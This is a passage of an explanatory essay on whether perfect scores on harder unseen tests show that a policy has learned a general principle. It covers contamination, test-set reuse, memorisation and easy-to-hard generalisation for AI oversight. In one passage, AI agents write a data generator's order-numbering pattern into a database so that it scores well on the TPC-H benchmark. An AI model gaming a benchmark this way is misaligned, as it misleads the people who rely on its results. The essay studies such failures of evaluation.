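# Does a perfect score on harder unseen tests show that a policy has learned a general principle?

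## The question and the argument behind it

Machine learning builds a system by adjusting it on example problems instead of writing out its rules by hand. Developers then test the system on problems it has not seen. Sometimes they make those problems harder than the examples, with bigger mazes or longer plans, and success on them is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Researchers have looked for it in game-playing agents, in networks that learn to solve small mazes and then face large ones, and in language models. Now and then a system solves all of the harder problems. It may well have learned the general principle behind them, rather than a stock of answers or a trick that happens to work on easy cases, but the score alone does not establish this.

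### An agent in a grid of rooms

In a simple game, a figure has to get from one room to an exit in another, on a floor of square rooms with doors between some of them. The system that moves the figure has a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. It applies equally well to a language model, whose policy is the rule that produces an answer to each question. Training adjusts the policy, in this case by rewarding it whenever the figure reaches the exit. Suppose that a developer trains a policy on ten thousand nine-room floors, which a small program lays out at random.

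That program fixes a distribution, meaning a source of problems together with the frequency of each kind. If the exit is in the north-east corner on nine floors out of ten, that frequency is part of the distribution, as is the number of rooms. A test set is a collection of problems that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure the policy. Floors from the same program with the same settings are in-distribution, and floors from any other source are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training source and the source of the test or later problems. A floor of a hundred rooms involves a shift, and so does a nine-room floor from a program that puts the exit in each corner equally often.

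Tests can differ from training in ways other than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares harder problems with problems that require the same procedure but take a different form. After training on small planning problems, language models improved on larger ones under nearly every training method. When the same procedures came in a different form, the gain was close to zero or negative.

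Researchers have built games much like the one above. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, built a dungeon of rooms and passages in which a number called the random seed determines each layout, so experimenters can train on one set of seeds and test on another. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, used a smaller game with one walled room on a seven-by-seven grid and a single goal square. Charniak trained policies on between one and sixteen layouts by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The policies finished 72 to 100 per cent of their training games, but only 5 to 9 per cent of games with the goal on a square where it had never been in training. A policy trained with the goal in only one position kept heading there after the goal moved, because the network's input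 is almost the same wherever the goal is.

A shift removes the assurance that success will carry over, but those games could still be solved. Charniak switched to another learning method, redrew the board so that the agent always stood at its centre, and built the symmetries of the grid into the network. After training on sixteen layouts, the new policies finished every test game.

### What follows from an ordinary test score

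When the distribution of problems does not shift, a test score gives strong assurance of how a system will perform on new problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions under which a test score estimates the expected error, which is the average error over the whole distribution. The test problems must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them, among other things. They must also be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

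How many is enough is a matter of arithmetic. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, to show that the gap between the measured and the expected error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test problems. If the error is simply the share of wrong answers and the test set holds *n* problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ

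$$|\text{measured error} - \text{expected error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a thousand test floors and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.043. If a policy fails on 10 per cent of the test floors, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on between 6 and 14 per cent of all floors from that program. Halving the margin takes four times as many test floors.

The formula does not refer to how the policy works or how the developer trained it. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set, provided that the test problems are independent samples from the distribution of interest. This generality makes the guarantee appealing, but the condition limits it. If the test floors come from the training distribution, the score estimates performance only on that distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua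 (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may pass the test by reacting to the grass, and then miss a cow on sand.

The estimate also measures only how often a policy succeeds, not how it does so. In CoinRun, a platform game for testing generalisation, the player starts on the left of each level and the coin is on the right. Kanagawa and Kaneko found that an agent choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completed about 62 per cent of the levels. Testing the agent on any fair sample of CoinRun levels would give a similar figure, but nobody would say that the agent understands the game.

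A harder test set changes which distribution the estimate describes. If the developer draws a thousand hundred-room floors independently from one program, the formula applies to the floors that program makes, even though the policy never saw floors like them in training. It does not apply to floors from other sources. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average loss (the penalty for errors) on the test set minus the average loss on the training set. A policy with a perfect score on both has a gap of zero. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when the two sets come from different distributions, one may be easier, so a gap of zero need not mean perfect generalisation.

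### When agents took their tests on the training levels

Researchers have long tested learning systems on examples withheld from training. Around 1960, Woody Bledsoe used handwritten characters from forty people for training and characters from ten others for testing. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first such split. Reinforcement learning adopted the practice much later. Kirk and colleagues describe how its classic benchmarks, including the Atari video games, scored a policy in exactly the environment where it had trained.

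What this could hide became plain in 2018. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained policies on a simple version of the game Zelda, in which the player has to find a key and leave by a door without being killed. Some of the policies saw only Level 0 of the five levels that people had designed. These are their average scores after 60 million steps of training:

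| Level | Highest possible | Random play | Policy trained on Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.26 | 6.97 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.17 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 8.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 10.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 0.18 | −0.58 |

The policy scored near the maximum on the level it was trained on, but on three of the other four it did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth only to 1.91. Justesen and colleagues concluded that such policies memorise sequences of actions and that a different kind of training was necessary.

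Justesen and colleagues tried to fix this by having a program generate a new level for every game, which partly worked. In Frogs, where the player crosses a road and a river, a policy trained on generated levels of rising difficulty won 57 per cent of new games at the generator's hardest setting. It won none on the five levels designed by people, which the researchers judged to be about equally difficult. The policy no longer depended on particular levels, but it still depended on the levels coming from the generator.

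Later work found the same weakness on a larger scale. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that trained on a fixed sequence of levels and became competent at the first several, "giving an illusion of meaningful progress". When the experimenters shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Training on many levels did not always solve the problem. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still scored noticeably lower on new ones.

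Testing on new problems is now routine, and testing on harder ones seems to be a stricter version of the same check. If a policy that has only memorised its levels fails on a new level of the same kind, then one that solves much harder levels has presumably done more than memorise.

### The argument in five premises

A score by itself supports only a claim about the test's own distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a useful form for broader inferences, M(F) ∧ A → I, in which the measured performance M(F) of a set of models F, together with stated assumptions A, yields the inference I. Here the measurement is a perfect score on harder problems, and the inference is that the policy has learned a general principle, meaning a rule that gives the right answer throughout a stated domain. The following assumptions would connect the two.

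1. None of the test problems was in the training data.
2. A policy cannot answer from memory a problem it was not trained on.
3. No rule narrower than the general principle solves the harder problems.
4. A perfect score means that the policy almost never fails on problems of that kind.
5. A policy that does not fail on the harder problems will not fail on the others that the principle covers.

Therefore it has learned the general principle.

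Suppose that, in the game of rooms, the policy trains on nine-room floors and then reaches the exit on all of a thousand hundred-room floors. The principle might be to search by going through untried doors and turning back at dead ends. Its domain is every floor on which some path leads to the exit. The first two premises are meant to exclude memorisation, in which the policy replays stored routes. The third deals with a policy that follows a rule that works only on certain floors, such as heading north-east whenever a door allows it. Such rules can succeed on small floors but, according to the argument, not on large ones.

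The fourth premise extends the argument from the thousand floors in the test to all the floors that the same program could produce. The fifth extends it to the rest of the domain, such as floors whose rooms form a ring, if the program never makes any. Anyone who accepts the perfect score but doubts the conclusion has to reject at least one of the five premises.

The argument is attractive partly because people reason this way about each other. If a teacher sets two-digit multiplications for homework and a pupil then gets every four-digit one right in class, the teacher will say that the pupil knows how to multiply. The argument is also easy to apply, because it requires only harder problems with known answers, not an examination of the system's internals. And a single experiment seems to rule out both memorization and shallow rules.

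Such results are also rare. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the records of thousands of language models to sort the questions of six benchmarks into ten grades of difficulty. Seven models of up to 14 billion parameters were then trained on one grade at a time and tested on the others. Gains were largest between neighbouring grades and shrank with distance, and in some cases the model did worse than before training. Earlier studies had disagreed about how far training on easy problems helps with hard ones. A perfect score on harder problems therefore looks like a different kind of result, and so do the near-perfect scores of 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

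### Easy cases that people can check

The argument matters for AI safety because people can check a system's work on easy problems but would like to rely on it for hard ones. Correct answers to hard problems are expensive, and sometimes nobody has them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) treats this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a system a good training signal when it is difficult to tell whether its outputs are right. In its experiments, a language model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as a model given college ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes the aim as getting models to excel at hard tasks for which human supervision may not be available.

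The question matters more when the hard task is itself safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines proposals to hand more and more of that research to AI agents. Much of the research lacks clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when they judge the results. One option is to train agents on a related task that people can mark, and to rely on the skill carrying over to the task that matters. In the paper's example, agents are trained to predict the outcomes of existing tests of a model's honesty, and the task that matters is designing an experiment that would reveal whether a model is being honest.

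Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recast alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers want, as a problem of generalisation. A developer would write down many specific requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to resemble human driving on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. The developer would train on some of the requirements and test on others. The mathematical guarantee would then hold again, this time for new requirements from the same source. They acknowledge that it remains an open question whether that source captures what the developer wants.

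A harder test set can contain only problems whose answers somebody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. Testers can at most examine a system on the hardest problems they can mark, then argue from the results to how it would do on problems they can't. That last step would rely on the fifth premise.

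## What counts as unseen

The first premise is that none of the test problems was in the training data. In the game of rooms, each floor is generated from a numbered seed, so a developer can ensure this by keeping some seeds out of training. This is harder to check for language models because companies train them on huge collections of text from the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that when a model is tested, we neither know nor control what data it was trained on.

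A problem that testers believe is new may not be new to the policy. The training data may contain an exact copy or a paraphrase of it, both of which are contamination. The problem may also come from the same generator or template as the training problems. Or developers may have used the test set so often that its scores influenced the policy, even though the policy never trained on it.

### Exact copies

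SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real issue report in one of twelve public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Scores on these tasks became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped publishing its own scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

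The company first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and dated its introduction to around Django 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the original human repair and the tests, and fifteen turns to draw out details. Judge models graded the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the lines that a repair had changed. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to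 produce details of both the description and the repair.

This kind of questioning works well on code, because a repair contains many arbitrary names and comments that nobody could deduce. It would reveal much less about a problem whose answer is a single number. Failure to recite a text also doesn't rule out exposure, since a model may have benefited from a text it cannot recite. OpenAI's examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores.

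The tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring systems in the benchmark's top ten differed by less than the errors in its tests. A perfect score would have been suspicious, because a model could hardly pass all 500 tasks without having seen some of the answers. OpenAI now recommends a different set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

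In a simpler check for mathematics problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and counted how often they supplied the rest exactly. The test included problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems; AIME, an annual American competition; and LiveMathBench, using problems that date from May 2025.

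| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when the end of each question was cut off. Its recall disappeared on problems published after the model, which is strong evidence that the older ones were in its training data. Using recent problems is therefore a good way to avoid exact copies, but it does not exclude an old problem that someone has reworded and republished.

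### The same problem in other words

Developers often filter training data by removing any text that shares a long run of words with a test problem. A paraphrase or translation of the problem passes through this filter. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three ways of detecting familiarity on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and got very different results.

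Researchers first searched the web for 513 of the test questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8 per cent of the questions met that standard. The search depends on matching words, so it misses most paraphrases. Finding a page on the web also doesn't prove that a given model was trained on it.

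Reddy and Karmakar then hid either one of the wrong answers or one word of the question in each of the same 513 questions, and asked six models to restore it. On average, this flagged 72.5 per cent of the questions. They compare the result with random guessing, which would almost never find a missing word. But a fluent model can often fill a gap in a sentence that wasn't in its training data, so the true share of questions the models had already seen is probably a good deal lower.

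In the third experiment GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent on paraphrases, and to 54.5 per cent when the new version described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. These drops are consistent with the models relying partly on familiar wording. But indirect descriptions may simply be harder to understand, and one of the six models, GPT-4o itself, scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases. A rewording test can also miss contamination altogether if a model was trained on many versions of a question, because one more version will not lower its accuracy.

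### New problems from a familiar source

A generator can produce problems that match nothing in the training data and still give the policy an advantage. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes an example involving a database system that AI agents had written. TPC-H is a benchmark that measures how fast a database answers questions about invented customers and orders, and a program called dbgen produces the data at whatever size the tester wants. The agents had noticed that dbgen numbers the orders in a fixed pattern, using eight consecutive numbers and then skipping twenty-four. They wrote the pattern into the code so that the system could calculate where each order was stored instead of looking it up.

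The shortcut works on a data set of any size, so a tester who moved from small data sets to large ones would see it succeed every time. People could find the formula in this case by reading the code, but a trained network has no such formula to read. The practical check is to test the network on problems from another source, as Justesen and colleagues did when they moved their Frogs policy from generated levels to levels designed by people. Failure on the new source does not prove that the policy relied on the old one, because the new problems may be harder, and success is informative only if the two sources really differ.

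Language models can have a similar advantage when their developers train them on many questions of the kind used in a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions, the difference fell to half a point on each test.

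On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no lead until the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format. A lead of about the same size then appeared, which leaked questions would not easily explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and a pupil who practises for an examination does learn something. Their remedy makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not measure how well any model would have done on a kind of question it had never practised.

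### Test sets that have guided development

Suppose a team tests fifty versions of its policy on the same 1,000 floors, each with a hundred rooms, and publishes the best result. If every version fails on 0.3 per cent of such floors, each has a chance of 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of solving all 1,000. If the versions also fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The team would then probably publish a perfect score for a policy no better than the other forty-nine.

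No test floor has entered the training data here, and keeping the floors secret would not help. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that once the choice of model depends on test results, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so guarantees such as Hoeffding's inequality no longer apply directly.

In practice, reusing a test set has done much less harm than this suggests. The largest study of the question, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout a competition, and a second, unused part decides the final ranking. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point, even among the best entries. The exceptions had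 special causes: one competition had not split its data at random, another had only 90 examples in the first part of its test set, and a third drew all its data from seven people.

Another way to detect overfitting to a reused test set is to build a second one in the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on one and by 11 to 14 per cent on the other, but models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, and by an even larger margin. If years of tuning had improved scores only on the old test set, the later models should have lost their lead. The new pictures were probably a little harder, despite the care taken to match them, and it is difficult to separate that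 cause from overfitting with a rebuilt test set.

Allouah and Duchi describe Blum and Hardt's explanation for why reuse did so little damage: researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the previous record and ignore other results, so little information leaks from the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, as its title indicates, which is that the models are similar to each other. My example of the fifty versions assumed instead that the versions fail independently.

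Real versions of one policy tend to fail on the same floors, so there are far fewer chances for one to get a perfect score by luck. Even when van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately chose training settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid, the inflation was real but often small, and the ranking of models stayed essentially the same.

Most of this reassurance concerns rankings. Hardt stresses in his essay that model rankings carry over from one data set to another to a surprising degree, whereas scores do not. The reassurance therefore applies less to a perfect score. A policy that scores 100 per cent on a familiar test set might score 97 on a rebuilt one and still rank first.

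Since the Kaggle study, benchmarks have also come to often report results on many tasks at once, which gives developers more to react to. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attacker who made thousands of submissions to four language-model benchmarks. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on the reused test set and on fresh data averaged 8.4 points across the benchmarks when the feedback covered separate tasks, and 4.1 points when it covered only new best overall scores. They leave open how often such gaps arise in ordinary development.

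Keeping test sets private may not help much either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that those with private test sets stopped distinguishing the best models about as often as public ones. But only four of the 60 were private, and a benchmark can also stop distinguishing models because they have all mastered the task.

### When training on the test set brings no advantage

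If it matters whether a policy has seen the test problems, then training on them should raise its score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this directly. They trained one copy of a language model on a benchmark's training set and another, the "oracle", on its test set, and then gave both copies the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{score when trained on the test set} - \text{score when trained on the training set}}{\text{score when trained on the test set}}.$$

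One benchmark was MATH, which has 12,500 competition problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, scored 74.00 per cent after training on the test set and 74.04 per cent after training on the training set. The gap is (74.00 − 74.04)/74.00, or −0.05 per cent. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, the scores were 64.20 and 42.00 per cent, a gap of 34.6 per cent. The gap under reinforcement learning stayed below 1.6 per cent on other benchmarks, with another learning algorithm and with a Llama model.

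Chen and colleagues conclude that an unseen test set is no longer necessarily a good measure of generalisation. They suspect that the test sets contain little that the training sets do not.

The scores give some reason for caution. The model already scored 68.80 per cent before any of this training, so supervised fine-tuning made it worse, even when it trained on the test set. The large gap is therefore partly a comparison between two kinds of damage. The reinforcement-learning oracle reached only 74 per cent on problems it had trained on, and it would have come much closer to 100 if it had memorised the answers. Reinforcement learning of this kind never shows the model a solution. It rewards answers the model finds itself, so the model learns little from problems it never solves.

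### Harder, more distant and altered problems

In the first of the study's three stress tests, Chen and colleagues had another model sort the problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a specialist on each level. They compared each specialist with the average of the other four on that specialist's own training problems, and the gap grew to 9.1 points at the hardest level. The paper also gives scores on a balanced test set that none of the specialists had trained on, so readers can work out the same comparison there.

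| Level | Specialist's lead on its own training problems | Lead on the balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 (hardest) | 9.1 | 1.9 |

Scores on the balanced set move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so a lead of 1.9 points is less than one problem. The researchers also used that set to choose which stage of training to keep, an instance of the reuse described above. Most of the specialist's lead at level 5 therefore seems to come from having trained on those same problems. This exposure mattered most on the hardest problems, which a test of easy-to-hard generalisation relies on. Training on the easiest level left the 7-billion-parameter model's score on new level-5 problems unchanged at 50 per cent. A smaller model's score rose from 22.5 to 32.5 per cent after the same training, and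 to 47.5 per cent after training on level 5.

The second stress test measured what happens as problems become less similar to those in training. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with closely related texts and sorted the remaining problems into five bins by their distance from that group, as judged by a program that compares meanings. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, relative to the untrained model:

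| Model | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |

Each bin had only 80 test problems, so the 2.5-point loss is a difference of two problems. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence than the final drop below zero. It fits the idea that training taught something specific to one area of mathematics, though distance in meaning is only a rough guide to whether two problems need the same method.

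For the third test, a language model rewrote problems so that they stated a false rule and required the solver to use it. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, and the solver had to find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under this rule the answer is 3, but the trained model followed the usual order and answered 1. Accuracy fell from 74.8 per cent on the ordinary problems to 41.2 per cent on the altered ones, and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the smaller model. Three doctoral students audited 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5 per cent unsolvable, far too few to explain the fall.

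This result does not prove Chen and colleagues' claim that the model recites knowledge and does not reason. They give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness or left it unchanged. The model also solved two in five of the altered problems, which required applying the new rule. And a solver that keeps to the ordinary order of operations may have learned a general principle but failed to set it aside when told to.

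### What a gap near zero can mean

The gap may vanish because the test set is redundant, or because the model had already learned everything it could by this method from the training set. A policy that had learned the general principle would also show a gap of zero. If a policy trained on the training set gets every test problem right, the gap can't be positive, because no oracle can score more than 100 per cent. We therefore can't use the gap to tell whether a perfect score came from a principle or from something narrower.

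Contamination may also explain the result. If the original model's training data from the internet already included both sets, neither was unseen, and it would make little difference which one the researchers used. Wu and colleagues found that the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on which this study's model builds, could complete 21.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60 per cent of each. Chen and colleagues argue that leakage is ruled out because both trained copies clearly outperformed the original model. But Wu and colleagues raised a related Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by giving rewards at random, which cannot have taught it any mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

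So an improvement after training does not rule out contamination, though contamination does not explain every result. The random rewards did little to improve a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, the type Chen and colleagues used. They also found a gap of only 0.16 per cent on MATH with Llama-3-8B, and a closely related Llama model showed little recall of such problems. None of these explanations requires the model to have memorised its answers, and we cannot tell from the gap alone which is correct.

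### Problems that nobody had solved

The clearest example of an unseen problem is an open problem, one that nobody had solved when training ended. The training data cannot have contained the answer, even in paraphrase, and developers cannot have tuned the policy against it. Testers still need a way to recognise a correct answer. Mathematics provides one, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems have proved some previously open conjectures.

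The training data may still have contained partial results on an open problem and the methods that its solution combines, so the problem can be less unfamiliar than its history suggests. Unlike ordinary test questions, open problems can't be drawn at random by the thousand from a known source, so a policy that solves one has not shown how often it would solve others.

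## What counts as memorised

The second premise is that a policy cannot answer a problem from memory if it was not trained on that problem. Whether this is true depends on what the policy stores and how it uses what it stores. The stored answer to one problem is useless for any other, but a policy can also store things that help with problems it was not trained on.

### From stored answers to stored methods

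The simplest kind of memory is a table that lists every training problem with its answer. In the game of rooms, the table would hold a route for each of the ten thousand training floors. It would have no entry for any other floor, so the policy could only guess there.

A slightly more capable policy finds the training floor most similar to the new one and replays the route from that floor. If the two floors differ only by a door that the route does not use, the policy reaches the exit on a floor it has never seen. Charniak's policy did something similar but less successful when it kept heading for the old goal square after the goal had moved. Copying works where similar problems have the same answer, so it doesn't work for multiplication, where changing a single digit changes the product.

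A policy can also join memorised fragments. Suppose any two neighbouring rooms have either a door or a wall between them. Nine rooms in a square then have twelve places for a door, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. If all patterns are equally likely, ten thousand training floors of this size will include about 91 per cent of them. A hundred rooms in a square have 180 such places and about 10⁵⁴ patterns, so a large floor is almost certain to be new. But every three-by-three block within it has one of the 4,096 small patterns. A policy that has memorised how to cross each kind of block could go from block to block towards the exit and solve many large floors. It would fail on a floor where the only path first leads far away from the exit.

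Finally, a policy can store a method and apply it to a new case. A pupil who multiplies 34 by 27 on paper recalls a few one-digit products, such as 4 × 7 = 28, and adds up 600 + 210 + 80 + 28 to get 918. The pupil has memorised the method and the one-digit products, but not the answer. There is no sharp line between this and joining fragments, but adding up partial products always gives the right answer, whereas going to the next block towards the exit can fail.

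So the second premise is true of the table but not of memorisation in general. Copying the nearest example and joining fragments can both solve unseen problems by relying on stored training examples rather than on a rule that covers those problems.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of text, "comprehension" for learned associations that survive rewording, and "reasoning" for a search whose steps and stopping point depend on the problem. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics questions may have to reason to solve a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next out of something like muscle memory. The new question is unseen in both cases, so a correct answer alone does not show whether the model reasoned.

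### How large a table would have to be

Counting the possible inputs can at least rule out a lookup table. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most about 120 billion of their products, so the chance that it has stored the product of a random pair is at most about one in 10²⁹. A table of all the products would weigh hundreds of billions of tonnes even at one silicon atom per product. A policy that correctly multiplies a thousand such pairs, chosen at random, is therefore not looking up the answers.

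However, the relevant count is the number of cases that make a difference to the answer, not the number of problems. If the question is only whether the product is even, there are still 10⁴⁰ pairs, but a table with one entry for each of the four combinations of even and odd is enough. Those four entries are also a general principle, since they give the right answer for every pair of whole numbers. A huge number of possible problems is therefore no evidence against a small table of the right features, and such a table need not be a shortcut.

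### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a huge table. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block was arguing against a view inspired by this test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

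The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. Block supposes that programmers list every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

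Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. In Block's view, a machine that only looks up replies could not be intelligent, though Martians could be, even if their minds worked quite differently from people's.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. One easily found behavioural difference is that the table runs out if the conversation goes on past the hour. Block points out that the programmers could prepare a table for a test of any given length, but they would have to know the length beforehand. A tester who set a longer test after the table was finished would expose the machine. This is a good reason to test policies on problems larger than any in training.

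The more familiar objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even if the judge had only ten sentences to choose from at each of fifty turns, the table would need 10⁵⁰ branches, roughly one for every atom in the Earth. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what intelligence is. That seems right, but a developer with a trained policy wants to know what the policy's behaviour is evidence for. No real policy can contain such a table, so sensible replies in many freely chosen conversations are strong evidence that it isn't using one.

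Ruling out a lookup table does not show what method a policy uses instead. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. This lets Jones play brilliantly in positions that nobody has recorded, with almost no memory. The objection that a table would be too large therefore does not rule out Jones's method.

### Agents with random rewards

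In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) found that how much there is to remember partly determines whether a trained network turns into something like the table Block's programmers set out to build. Earlier work had shown that networks can learn randomly assigned labels for their training examples, which they can do only by memorising. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau adapted the idea to agents that learn from rewards.

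One of their agents controlled a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. The researchers divided the agent's possible situations into three ranges. With a set probability, they multiplied the reward in each range by a random number between −1 and 1. Each training seed had its own fixed numbers. With one seed, the agent easily memorised the random rewards. With a hundred, memorising them was much harder, and the agent mostly learned the true reward, which all the seeds shared.

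The same test is less informative on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. An agent has to keep the pole up to collect any positive reward, even a random one, so it also does well at the original task.

With ordinary rewards, the throwing agent needed few training seeds. Its average score on 100 new seeds, where closer to zero is better, was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred. But when the researchers used five boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, it still did worse on new seeds than on the hundred it had trained on. In a task with pictures of handwritten digits, a larger network perfectly memorised random labels for 10,000 images. Training on many problems therefore makes memorisation harder, but a large enough network may still memorise them.

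### Changing a problem the model has solved

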